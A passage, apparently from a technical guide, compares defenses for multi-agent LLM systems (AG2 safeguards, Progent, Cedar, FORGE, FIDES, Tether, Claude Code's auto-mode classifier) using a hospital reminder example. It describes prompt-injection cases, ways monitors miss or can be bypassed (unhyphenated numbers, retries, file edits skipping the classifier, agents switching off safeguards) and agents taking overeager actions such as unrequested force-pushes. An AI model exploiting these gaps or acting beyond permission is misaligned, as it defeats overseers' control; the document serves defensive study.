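Masking hides the phone and social security numbers from the planner, which can still read each patient's name, age and diagnosis. A phone number written as "555 0123" would get through, because the pattern requires a hyphen. The administrator could also pass the numbers to the planner, because its system message tells it to report what patient information it receives and no rule covers what it sends to the planner. This didn't happen in AG2's printed run.

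The phone number pattern on AG2's page will not catch any phone numbers if a developer copies it as written. Its backslashes are doubled, which is correct in a JSON file but wrong in the type of Python string on the page, so the check would look for literal backslashes. The notebook accompanying the work of Cui and colleagues has a working version. Because the faulty pattern causes no error message, the developer should send an invented phone number along the route and confirm that AG2 logs a violation.

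The second rule uses a language model because planted commands can be worded in any way. In AG2's run, the model detected the command to extract patient data, and the notice "BLOCKED: Malicious tool output detected" replaced the function's result for both patients. This also removed the harmless greeting, so the administrator had no text to send.

Blocking doesn't end the conversation. The policy file has no action for ending it, so the example relies on a sentence in the planner's prompt telling it to return "TERMINATE" if it detects a violation. This works only if the planner recognizes the block notice and follows the instruction. The planner also returns "TERMINATE" when the job is finished, so the last message is the same in AG2's runs with and without safeguards. To tell whether a violation occurred, a staff member reading the log the next morning would have to look for the separate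 entries that AG2 prints for each check, violation and action. It would be safer to have ordinary code close the chat when a violation entry appears.

### How accurate the message checks were

AG2's safeguards follow a design called Maris. *Safeguard-by-Development* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Maris on a five-agent version of the hospital team, a supply-chain assistant and a film recommender, with a locally run language model judging the messages. The hospital test used 20 requests that had all exposed patient data when the team ran without safeguards.

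The paper reports the check's precision, the share of flagged messages that contained forbidden data, and its recall, the share of messages with forbidden data that it flagged. The headline averages are 97.2% precision and 93.4% recall, but these match only one of the two models in the paper's results, Qwen2-72B. The averages for the other, Llama 3.1 70B, work out to 82.8% precision and 100% recall.

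Both models caught every message containing patient data in the hospital test. This test was fairly easy because most of the data came in labeled fields such as "name" and "age". Even so, half of Llama's flags under one privacy requirement were wrong, because it mistook the search settings "max_age" and "min_age" for patients' ages. In the supply-chain test, the forbidden figures appeared inside long explanations, and Qwen missed a third of the messages that contained them, including one that stated a transport cost outright. That miss rate would be far too high for patient records.

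The checks nearly doubled the hospital team's running time, adding 37 to 42 seconds per request. When Cui and colleagues set every rule to block, the delay disappeared because the agents often abandoned the job as soon as they received a blocked message. The researchers judged usefulness by comparing the wording of answers with and without safeguards, which doesn't show whether a patient would have received a usable message. Masking hid patients' names from the hospital team's email-writing tool, so other code would have to fill in the placeholders before the emails went out.

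### Triggers and conditions on tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules about agents' actions. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions that must all be true, and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. Other rules can stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

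In one test, the researchers gave a programming agent risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent hadn't written the flaw they were meant to catch. In the other 23, they flagged 91% of the programs, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would, and let about one in six run because they were harmless. In an unattended run, nobody could pick out the harmless programs, so the rules would have to stop them too.

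The rules for a household robot stopped every hazardous task in the test but also reduced success on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule allowed pouring only onto objects on an approved list, so the robot could water a houseplant but not pour water on a laptop. Checking the conditions took about one to three milliseconds on average, far less time than Maris's model-based checks took.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules for programs caught 87.26% of the risky cases it had not been given. Some of the model's rules were too narrow or too broad. One about sensitive files covered only the files in its examples, and one about pouring liquids banned all pouring, even onto plants.

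### Permissions that grow only with approval

People who write rules before a run can't anticipate everything the agents will legitimately need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent whose user asks it to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the agent now needs tools for reading messages and posting. One of those messages contains a planted order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both the legitimate request and the attack reach the agent as text returned by a tool.

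Progent refuses any tool call that no rule allows. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, and Progent applies the forbidding rules first. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside content, and may propose changes as the agent learns more.

A solver, a program that works out whether one set of logical conditions implies another, then compares the old policy with the new one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if every call it allows was already allowed under the old one. Any other change needs approval. In the example, restricting Slack messages to Alice needs no approval, but adding a tool for sending email does. So an attacker who deceives the model still can't gain a new permission without approval.

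For an unattended run, the developer decides in advance whether to refuse such requests, accept them, or accept them only for certain tools. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the shares were 70.3% and 3.9%. The approver in these tests accepted every request, to represent a careless user, so the results show how well the model wrote and updated the rules but not the benefit of refusing expansions.

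The first set of rules, with no later updates, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% without making the agent less useful. This is a good reason to refuse all new permissions overnight. A job that turned out to need another tool would stop until a staff member could approve the tool in the morning.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may loosen Progent's rules during an update. The solver's comparison prevents this only if a person or a rule blocks the unsafe changes. Progent also doesn't check text the agent writes to the user, or stop attacks that use only permitted calls. For example, if the hospital's policy allowed any wording in a text message, an attacker could have the administrator send patients false cancellations.

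### Translating written instructions into Cedar

Many organizations already have written policies that they could turn into rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate such documents into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for stating who may do what. One model drafts rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the policy documents. Cedar's software checks the draft for syntax errors, mismatches with the tools, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second model judges whether the rules match the original text, and the first model revises them. The software can establish that a rule is well formed, but the second model or a person who reads the rules has to judge whether it is the rule the organization meant.

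Mondl and colleagues applied their Cedar rules to recorded runs of agents working with medical records. The written policy had 88 rules, and an earlier project had coded 23 of them by hand. The researchers also had a model copy further restrictions from that project's tool server. On ordinary tasks, with no attacker, the Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

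Mondl and colleagues present this as better coverage of the written policy. They did not measure whether agents could still do their work, so it doesn't show that the blocks were correct. The two rules that took effect most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before changing a record. Nobody is there to confirm overnight, so these rules would block every change. Another rule restricts each session to one patient, which would stop the outreach team at its second reminder. A policy written for staffed daytime work therefore needs editing before anyone translates it.

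Cedar also stores nothing between decisions, so other code has to track the run and supply facts such as whether the user has confirmed or the agent has switched to a different patient.

### A rule for sending one text message

The following rule is an illustration for the hospital's texting function. It assumes that the hospital sends reminders the day before an appointment.

```
default: refuse

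allow send_text(patient_id, phone, text)
  when caller = outreach_admin
   and patient_id has an appointment tomorrow
   and phone = number on record for patient_id
   and text = standard reminder for that appointment
   and the log has no reminder for that appointment
   and the log has fewer than 10 texts today

if any lookup fails: refuse
```

The wrapper looks up the appointment and the phone number in the hospital's database instead of trusting the agents' messages. If the patient's number is out of service and the administrator tries a relative's number, the call fails the third condition. The standard reminder has no space for a diagnosis, so it can't disclose that the patient has diabetes. The log prevents a restarted job from sending the same reminder twice.

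The wrapper should reserve a log entry before it sends each message. If it recorded the message only afterwards, a crash in between would leave no record of it, and the patient could get another copy. Reserving the entry first means a crash may leave a patient without their reminder, so a staff member should check any reservations the wrapper never confirmed.

Because the default is to refuse, the analyst's lookup function needs its own rule. If the hospital later adds an email function, the agents can't use it until someone writes a rule for that too. However, the texting rule doesn't limit reminders to the patients the staff member meant. It would allow a reminder to a patient with asthma, because that patient also has an appointment. The staff member could prevent this by choosing the recipients before leaving and having the wrapper check each text against that list.

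The phone condition works no matter where the agent got the number, because the database has the correct one. Without such a reference, a rule may need information about where the data came from.

### Limiting who can hand work to whom

A developer can also declare which agents may pass control to which others. The hospital could permit three handoffs: from the planner to the analyst, from the analyst to the administrator, and from the administrator back to the planner. The planner could then no longer skip the analyst's patient lookup and go straight to the administrator. The framework enforces this route, as AG2's graph-based channels do, even if the model that selects speakers would choose a different one.

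The supply-chain assistant that Cui and colleagues tested has a fixed route of this kind. One agent writes code and another checks it. The code runs only if it passes the check, and otherwise goes back to the first agent. This route ensures the code is checked, but the checking agent can still be wrong.

Declared routes control which agent acts next, not which agents can read the messages. Without the masking rule, the planner would still see the patients' phone numbers in the group chat. An agent can also ask another agent to do what it cannot do itself. An attacker who controlled the planner could pass a harmful request through the analyst to the administrator using only permitted handoffs. The texting function therefore needs its own rule that applies however the request arrives. A permitted route can also loop, as the hospital's does, so the chat still needs a round limit.

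### Whether checks help agents finish the job

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a case in which rules made agents both safer and more successful. The agents worked at a simulated airline service desk, where their tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbade it. In 78% of the observed failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

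Four small added checks, called gates, read the database and use no language model. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it. The others cover baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to a record the agent has not read.

With the gates, the success rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs with different random seeds improved almost as much, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test. When a gate refused a forbidden cancellation, the agent had a chance to do something else, but if the cancellation had gone through, the records would have been permanently wrong.

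Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. All 161 of its refusals matched the correct course of action for the task, compared with only 2 of the baggage gate's 42. In one task, a user gave false information to get a cancellation. The agents handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, but in at most 1 in 16 without them, because the cancellation gate used the booking record rather than the user's claims.

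The benefit of gates depends on what the tools already check. In a retail test where the tools refused forbidden changes, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when gates were added, a difference small enough to be chance. A bug in the gates had also blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues recommend leaving out the gate in such cases, or building the rule into the tool. Their positive result comes from only one type of work, and they wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks. Some of the improvement may also come from the explanations that agents received after a refusal.

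*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines code checks with a model that answers fixed questions about the conversation. On the same type of airline tasks, the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts rose for four agents and fell for two. On telephone troubleshooting, it rose for all eight agents, from 74.6% to 82.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The troubleshooting setup also checked for agents that gave up too early, so those gains are weaker evidence that the method prevents forbidden actions.

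This system also lets the third version of a change to a record through unchecked after sending back the first two. That may be reasonable if the aim is to improve the agent's work without blocking it, but in the hospital, the administrator could get a forbidden text through by trying three times.

### Choosing the policy's defaults

Most of these systems allow anything that no rule covers.

| System | What a rule examines | If no rule applies |
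|---|---|---|
| AG2's safeguards | Text on one route | The text passes |
| AgentSpec | An event or action and its context | The action goes ahead |
| Progent | A tool's name and arguments | Progent refuses the call |
| Cedar rules of Mondl and colleagues | A tool call and facts about the run | The call goes ahead |
| Gates of Reddy and colleagues | A tool call and the database | The call goes ahead |

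In an unattended run, it is better to refuse tool calls by default and allow only those the developer has listed. The developer knows roughly which actions the job needs, but nobody can list every harmful one. Agents will sometimes be unable to make a legitimate call because the developer forgot to list it. Nobody can list every acceptable message between agents, so for messages the developer usually has to block particular content or replace free text with fixed fields.

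Developers can also design tools that need simpler rules. If the texting function accepts only an appointment number and writes the reminder itself, the wrapper does not have to check the wording, as it would if the function accepted any text. Patterns remain useful for data with a fixed format, such as social security numbers. A language model can detect forbidden content in other forms, but the developer has to measure its mistakes separately.

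The message an agent receives after a refusal affects what it does next. By default, Shi and colleagues' system gives the reason for the refusal and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps the agent finish legitimate work, and it is reasonably safe if the policy refuses every unlisted call. If the policy allows unlisted calls, the same advice encourages the agent to look for a way around the rule. Some agents don't change their approach after a refusal. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly refused the agent, which failed all five attempts. The hospital's wrapper could return the message "this appointment already has a reminder; do not retry" and end the run after three refusals.

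The developer also has to decide what happens when a check breaks. Reddy and colleagues' gates let the call through, so that a fault in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. Mondl and colleagues' system fails closed, meaning that it refuses the call. Refusing is safer for a text message that can't be unsent.

The agents should not be able to edit the policy or switch off the wrapper. AG2 has a function that removes all safeguards in one call, and an agent that can run code inside the same program could call it. The wrapper should run where the agents' code can't reach it, and only named staff should be able to change the policy.

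Different people may need to write different parts of the policy. Progent supports layers, so that a hospital's permanent rules take priority over those for a particular job. Lower layers can't allow a call that the top layer forbids, or forbid one that it explicitly allows. The hospital should therefore put its prohibitions in the top layer and grant most permissions lower down.

Whoever maintains the rules should also review the refused calls regularly. A rule as inaccurate as the airline's baggage gate would mostly block legitimate work. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn off the protection entirely if the rules are too strict.

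## Following data from one agent to another

The hospital's database can be used to confirm a phone number, but there is no similar reference for checking free text. Suppose the administrator can also email an outside company that manages the clinic's bookings. The analyst looks up a patient, which is its job. The planner turns the analyst's report into an instruction to book a double appointment with the diabetes nurse, and the administrator emails this to the booking company, an approved recipient. The email gives an outsider information about the patient's health, but rules on single calls would allow every step, and a pattern search would find no phone number or social security number.

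The check on the email fails because nothing connects the planner's sentence to the medical record. When an agent restates a message, its model writes new text that doesn't show where the content came from. Instructions planted in a web page lose their origin in the same way. If the administrator reads the page and reports its contents, the planner receives the instructions as a message from a fellow agent. A later check therefore needs a record of which sources and agents the data came from, called its provenance, and software outside the models has to keep that record.

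### Labels that spread with the data

A provenance label is a tag that the surrounding program attaches to data when it enters the system. Labeling data this way is called information-flow control, a method decades older than language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, using two kinds of label. A confidentiality label marks data as public or secret, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted.

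An output carries the labels of everything that went into it. If a model produces z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔, the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Public joined with secret gives secret, and trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted. A more detailed confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and the join keeps only those on both lists. If Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

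It is hard to tell which parts of the input a language model used, so the program assumes that the model used all of it. The program therefore gives every message an agent writes all the labels in that agent's history.

Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against the policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. One allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the call or its arguments, which stops instructions planted in that data from triggering such actions. The other allows data to be sent only to people who have permission to read it, which limits leaks whatever their cause.

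### Two labels in the hospital

The following example run uses two labels, confidential and untrusted. The agents send each other direct messages instead of using a group chat, and the planner gives the other two agents their tasks before either reports back. The policy blocks any email carrying both labels from being sent to an outside address.

| Step | Event | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The staff member asks for appointment reminders | None |
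| 2 | The administrator reads the booking company's web page, which contains a planted order to include every patient's diagnosis | Untrusted |
| 3 | The analyst looks up the patients | Confidential |
| 4 | The planner combines both agents' reports into one instruction | Confidential, untrusted |
| 5 | The administrator requests an email to the booking company | Confidential, untrusted: refused |

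The rule takes effect at step 5 because that is the first action that would send anything out of the hospital. It applies regardless of how the planner worded its instruction or whether any model detected the attack.

However, the same rule would allow the email about the diabetes nurse. No hostile text influenced that email, so it is confidential but not untrusted. To stop it, the hospital would need the rule about permitted readers, which would block every email to the booking company that drew on a patient's record.

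### When almost everything becomes confidential

Labels can also block harmless messages. After step 4, the planner's history contains both kinds of data, so everything it writes afterward carries both labels. If it then sends an email asking whether the booking company is open on Monday, the rule blocks that email too. This problem is called over-labeling, or "label creep". Labels would spread faster in AG2's group chat, where the manager broadcasts every message. One patient record would make all three agents' later messages confidential, and one web page would make them all untrusted.

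Lists of permitted readers have a similar problem. Suppose the staff and Patient A may read A's record, and the staff and Patient B may read B's. Only the staff are on both lists, so an agent that has read both records can write only to them and could not send either patient a reminder.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how a team's layout affects over-labeling. The simulation, which used no language model, passed labels through random tasks of 20 tool calls divided among five agents. A call counted as labeled if it introduced sensitive data or ran after its agent had received some. When four of the calls introduced sensitive data, sending messages through a central agent raised the share of labeled calls by about five percentage points compared with direct messages. The central agent forwarded data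 only to the agent that needed it, so a group chat that broadcasts everything would presumably raise the share further.

Dividing the work among more agents reduced over-labeling, although the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Letting only particular agents use the tools that return sensitive data also helped. Neither change eliminated over-labeling, because some tasks require passing sensitive data from one step to the next.

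Another remedy is to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from only those messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels, which would record how much information an output carries about each source. The question about Monday would then pass. But software would have to estimate the amount for each output, and an estimate that was too low would let patient data out.

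### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A planner that never reads untrusted text does not acquire the untrusted label. CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses such a planner. It is a language model that sees only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL by checking the plan before it runs, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks these tags at each tool call. Planted text can change a value, such as a name in a summary, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

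*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the collection of prompt-injection tests also used for Progent, and describes its task performance as comparable. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that label-based defenses, including CaMeL, reduced the share of completed tasks on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They also consider the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents unfair, because the defended agent must finish without human approval while the undefended agent in effect gets unlimited approvals.

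CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. It would therefore suit a job such as sending the standard reminder to every patient on a list, but not answering patients' replies, because the next step would depend on what each patient wrote.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner adapt. FIDES hides a tool result only if reading it would make the planner's label more restrictive. The planner sees a variable name in place of the text, and can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. It can also have a separate model answer a question about the hidden text in a fixed format. For example, the hospital's planner could ask whether a patient's reply confirms the appointment. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information from the reply, so the policy may allow it where it would block free text. If the planner needs the full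 text, it can open the variable, but the planner then takes on the text's labels.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt-injection attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks switched off, the extra work of hiding and revealing data reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, because also restricting what an observer could infer from an agent's choice of actions would forbid too much.

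Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, Prudentia, which gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human approval than FIDES did, which is the relevant measure for an unattended run. When people are available, they can vouch for a source instead of approving each action, so a user's email that lists ten tasks takes one question instead of ten. In the hospital, staff would have to vouch for any such source before leaving.

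CaMeL bars the model that reads untrusted text from using tools, which would severely limit an agent such as the analyst. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) removes this limit by letting a sub-agent read untrusted data and still call tools, as long as its labels permit each call. The sub-agent returns its answer as a labeled value, and the main agent must take on the label to open it.

### Rules over the history of a whole team

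CaMeL and FIDES both require a particular kind of planner. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, which attaches to an existing team of agents. FORGE is a monitor, a component that checks each event against the policy as it happens and can stop events that don't comply.

FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph. When a model writes a message, FORGE connects the message to everything in the history that the model received. When another agent replies to that message, FORGE connects the reply to it, so the graph continues from one agent to the next. This also works when agents run at the same time. A log may list the analyst's lookup before the administrator's email, but if the administrator wrote the email before receiving the analyst's report, the lookup did not influence it. FORGE follows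 the connections instead of the log order, so the lookup does not make the email confidential.

Developers write the policies in Datalog, a language of facts and rules that originated in database research. In simplified notation, a policy for the hospital's emails would look like this:

```
confidential(e)  if e is a result of lookup_patients
confidential(e)  if e depends on d and confidential(d)

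untrusted(e)     if e is a result of read_web_page
untrusted(e)     if e depends on d and untrusted(d)

refuse(a)        if a emails an outside address
                 and confidential(a) and untrusted(a)
```

The rules that spread the labels are recursive, meaning each refers to itself. FORGE can therefore trace the email back through the planner's instruction and the analyst's report to the patient's record, and could do so even if ten agents had restated the information in between.

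Before a tool call goes ahead, FORGE waits until the graph includes everything the call depends on, and then evaluates the rules. If any rule refuses the call, FORGE blocks it, even if other rules permit it. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

In a small test, a document contained a planted instruction to send secret merger plans to an outsider. A prompt that forbade leaks failed to stop the leak in all five trials, while a rule like the one above prevented it every time and still let the agent email a colleague a summary of a harmless report.

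Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on MALADE, a team of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. One agent retrieves drug information from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the policy requires it to get approval first. The approval must come from the agent's current session, so it cannot reuse approval from an earlier delegated task. The agents made 40 unauthorized requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. The final answer was correct in every trial in both conditions. Trials took longer with FORGE, averaging 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, because agents had to go back for approval. The refusal message told agents to keep asking until they got approval, so the test shows that FORGE can enforce an order of steps but not that the approvals involved any judgment.

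FORGE can also restrict what one agent reveals to another. Palumbo and colleagues divided a personal assistant into four agents, which deal with the user's private life, manager, project team and clients. The policy allows questions in only 4 of the 12 possible directions between agents. When the agent for the manager asked whether the user was free that week, the private agent's first answer mentioned doctor's appointments. FORGE refused to deliver it because it gave reasons for the user being unavailable, and the second answer gave only the times. A language model checks for such reasons, so a cleverly worded one can get through. Another rule lets a client receive unreleased project results only after a vice president approves. FORGE can check this without a model by looking for the approval in the graph.

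*SafeFlow* (2026), another system for teams of agents, uses a language model to find evidence for its labels. The system rejects any label outside a fixed list, and the model's explanation alone cannot authorize the release of data. This limit is sensible because attackers could plant text to trick a model that had the power to remove labels.

Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare the FIDES rules with their own policy on AgentDojo. Their policy checks the source of individual arguments. A recipient must come from the user's request or another trusted source, and the user must have asked for that kind of action. An agent can therefore write to an address the user gave, even after reading a hostile page. The test used GPT-4o. In each of the following results, the system also repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results.

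| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition alone | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tools chosen in advance by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES rules in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Argument rules in FORGE | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The FIDES figures show how much harm over-labeling can do. The test applied the FIDES rules to AgentDojo's standard agent, which does not hide untrusted text in variables as Microsoft's complete system does, so the figures do not describe that system. AgentDojo also counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts a forbidden call. Excluding attempts that FORGE blocked, the attack success rates fall to 0.3% for the FIDES rules and 0.2% for the argument rules. In the remaining cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE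 did not check because it was not a tool call.

FORGE covers only actions that pass through the points it monitors. It supports the Langroid and LangChain frameworks and Google's Agent Development Kit, so a developer using AG2 would have to write the code to connect it. FORGE can also intercept requests that a tool makes through two common web libraries, but not data that a program sends over the network by other means.

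### Observing what a command actually does

If agents can run programs, data can move without appearing in any message. One command might copy `patients.csv` into `reminder.txt`, and a later command might upload `reminder.txt` without mentioning patients. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) follows data through such commands by observing their side effects.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or use the network. From these it infers a sequence of simpler actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Tether holds each outgoing network request until it has checked that the policy allows the actions so far, and makes the file changes permanent only if the policy allows all the actions.

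Each file has labels, and copying data from one file to another passes them on. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, Tether lets an agent upload a harmless status report. After the agent copies a sensitive inventory into the same file, Tether refuses an identical upload command. The inventory's label would carry over through any number of intermediate copies.

Tether's policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so the proofs cover the same policy that runs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their test policy for runs of any length. One is that data labeled secret never enters the history of an agent that starts without any. The proofs apply to the actions that Tether infers, and only testing can show whether it infers the right ones. An agent instructed to attack Tether exposed gaps, including a kind of file link that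 Tether had missed. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which agents do programming and system administration, sometimes with a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks. It also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7% (2.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena). The language-model check in Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs.

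Over-labeling caused 17 of Tether's false blocks. A command that searches every file for a word opens them all, so Tether treated the agent as having read the secret files and blocked its later actions. Another 50 blocks involved unrequested edits to protected system files, which many operators would want to stop. The false-block rate may be higher on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined their policy using benchmark runs and used each task's description to set its permitted files and websites.

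A run was in scope only if every action ran in the foreground, Tether could record it, and Tether had a model of its effects. This excludes background processes, database queries, and attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges, such as putting harmful code in a file the agent is supposed to edit. Among the replayable runs outside the scope, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a check that reads the content. Banning background processes and databases would have intercepted another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively. In the hospital, such a ban would stop the analyst's lookup if the patient records were in a database.

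Sistla and colleagues leave teams of agents to future work. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, shows how files could carry labels from one agent to another. It stores the labels with the file, so they persist when a command ends and another agent's session begins. Tracking messages between agents would still require a system like FORGE.

### Labels for the hospital's night run

The hospital should label the lookup function's results as confidential and label web pages, incoming emails and patients' replies as untrusted. Any source without a label should count as both confidential and untrusted. Otherwise, if a developer forgot to label a new tool, its results would count as public and trusted.

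To limit over-labeling, ordinary code could start a separate conversation for each patient. Patient A's and Patient B's records would then never enter the same history, and the agents could still write to each patient. Code could also insert the phone number and appointment time into each reminder, so no agent has to read them.

Some jobs will need a way to remove a label. The hospital could let code remove labels from answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and require named staff, rather than a language model, to remove any others.

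Before the first night run, a developer can have an agent rewrite an invented patient record in entirely different words and try to email it to the booking company. The system should block the email. The developer should then have an agent that has read no records or web pages email the company to ask about its opening hours. If the system blocks that email too, a label is spreading further than it should.

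## Replacing the human reviewer with a model

Rules and labels can establish that a phone number matches the hospital's records or that an email draws on a patient's file, but not whether the staff member would have wanted the email sent. That depends on what the staff member asked for in ordinary language, which a language model can compare with the proposed action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a setting called auto mode in which a second model, the classifier, makes this comparison before actions run and allows or blocks them in place of a person. Unlike a critic agent, the classifier takes no part in the conversation, so the agent doing the work can't argue with it.

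Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. It is now the default mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic offers auto mode only within its own apps, so the hospital couldn't attach it to an AG2 team. A developer can copy the design, though, and both Anthropic and outside researchers have published error rates for it.

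### Which actions reach the classifier

In the design that Anthropic described in March, Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers.

1. It immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and any action that the user's own permission rules allow.
2. It also allows edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review and reverse those with version control.
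3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, and the starting of subagents (helper agents that take on part of the job).

A user's permission rules could easily bypass the classifier. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that many of those rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python, which can run any program. Auto mode suspends these broad rules until the user leaves it. Narrow rules stay in force, so a harmful argument to an approved command can still get through without review. Anthropic offers a setting that sends these commands to the classifier too.

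Edits to project files are a larger gap. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of them were file edits that never reached the classifier. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing the file that stored the system's state. If the hospital's outgoing texts waited in a project file and another program sent whatever the file contained, an agent could text a patient by editing that file. Claude Code now sends edits of certain protected files, such as its own settings, to the classifier, but the hospital's file would not be one of them.

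### A quick answer and a slower one

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs. If it is to block, the classifier reads the same input again and reasons before answering, and the second verdict is final. Most actions need only the first verdict, which saves computation.

Anthropic tested the March version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. An employee had refused each of the overeager actions at the time, or someone had flagged it afterward.

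| | False blocks, ordinary work | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both answers | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower answer reduces false blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also allows dangerous actions that the quick answer had stopped. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because programmers would give up on a tool that kept interrupting them. For an irreversible action at night, a developer could reasonably keep the stricter quick answer and deal with the extra refusals in the morning.

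The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, when one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

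### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's other text, because an agent can write persuasive reasons for a bad action, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it. It also removes tool results, since hostile text usually arrives there. For example, an agent may read a file that tells it to send the project's passwords to a web address. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still block the resulting tool call because the call would send passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

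Anthropic tested other inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

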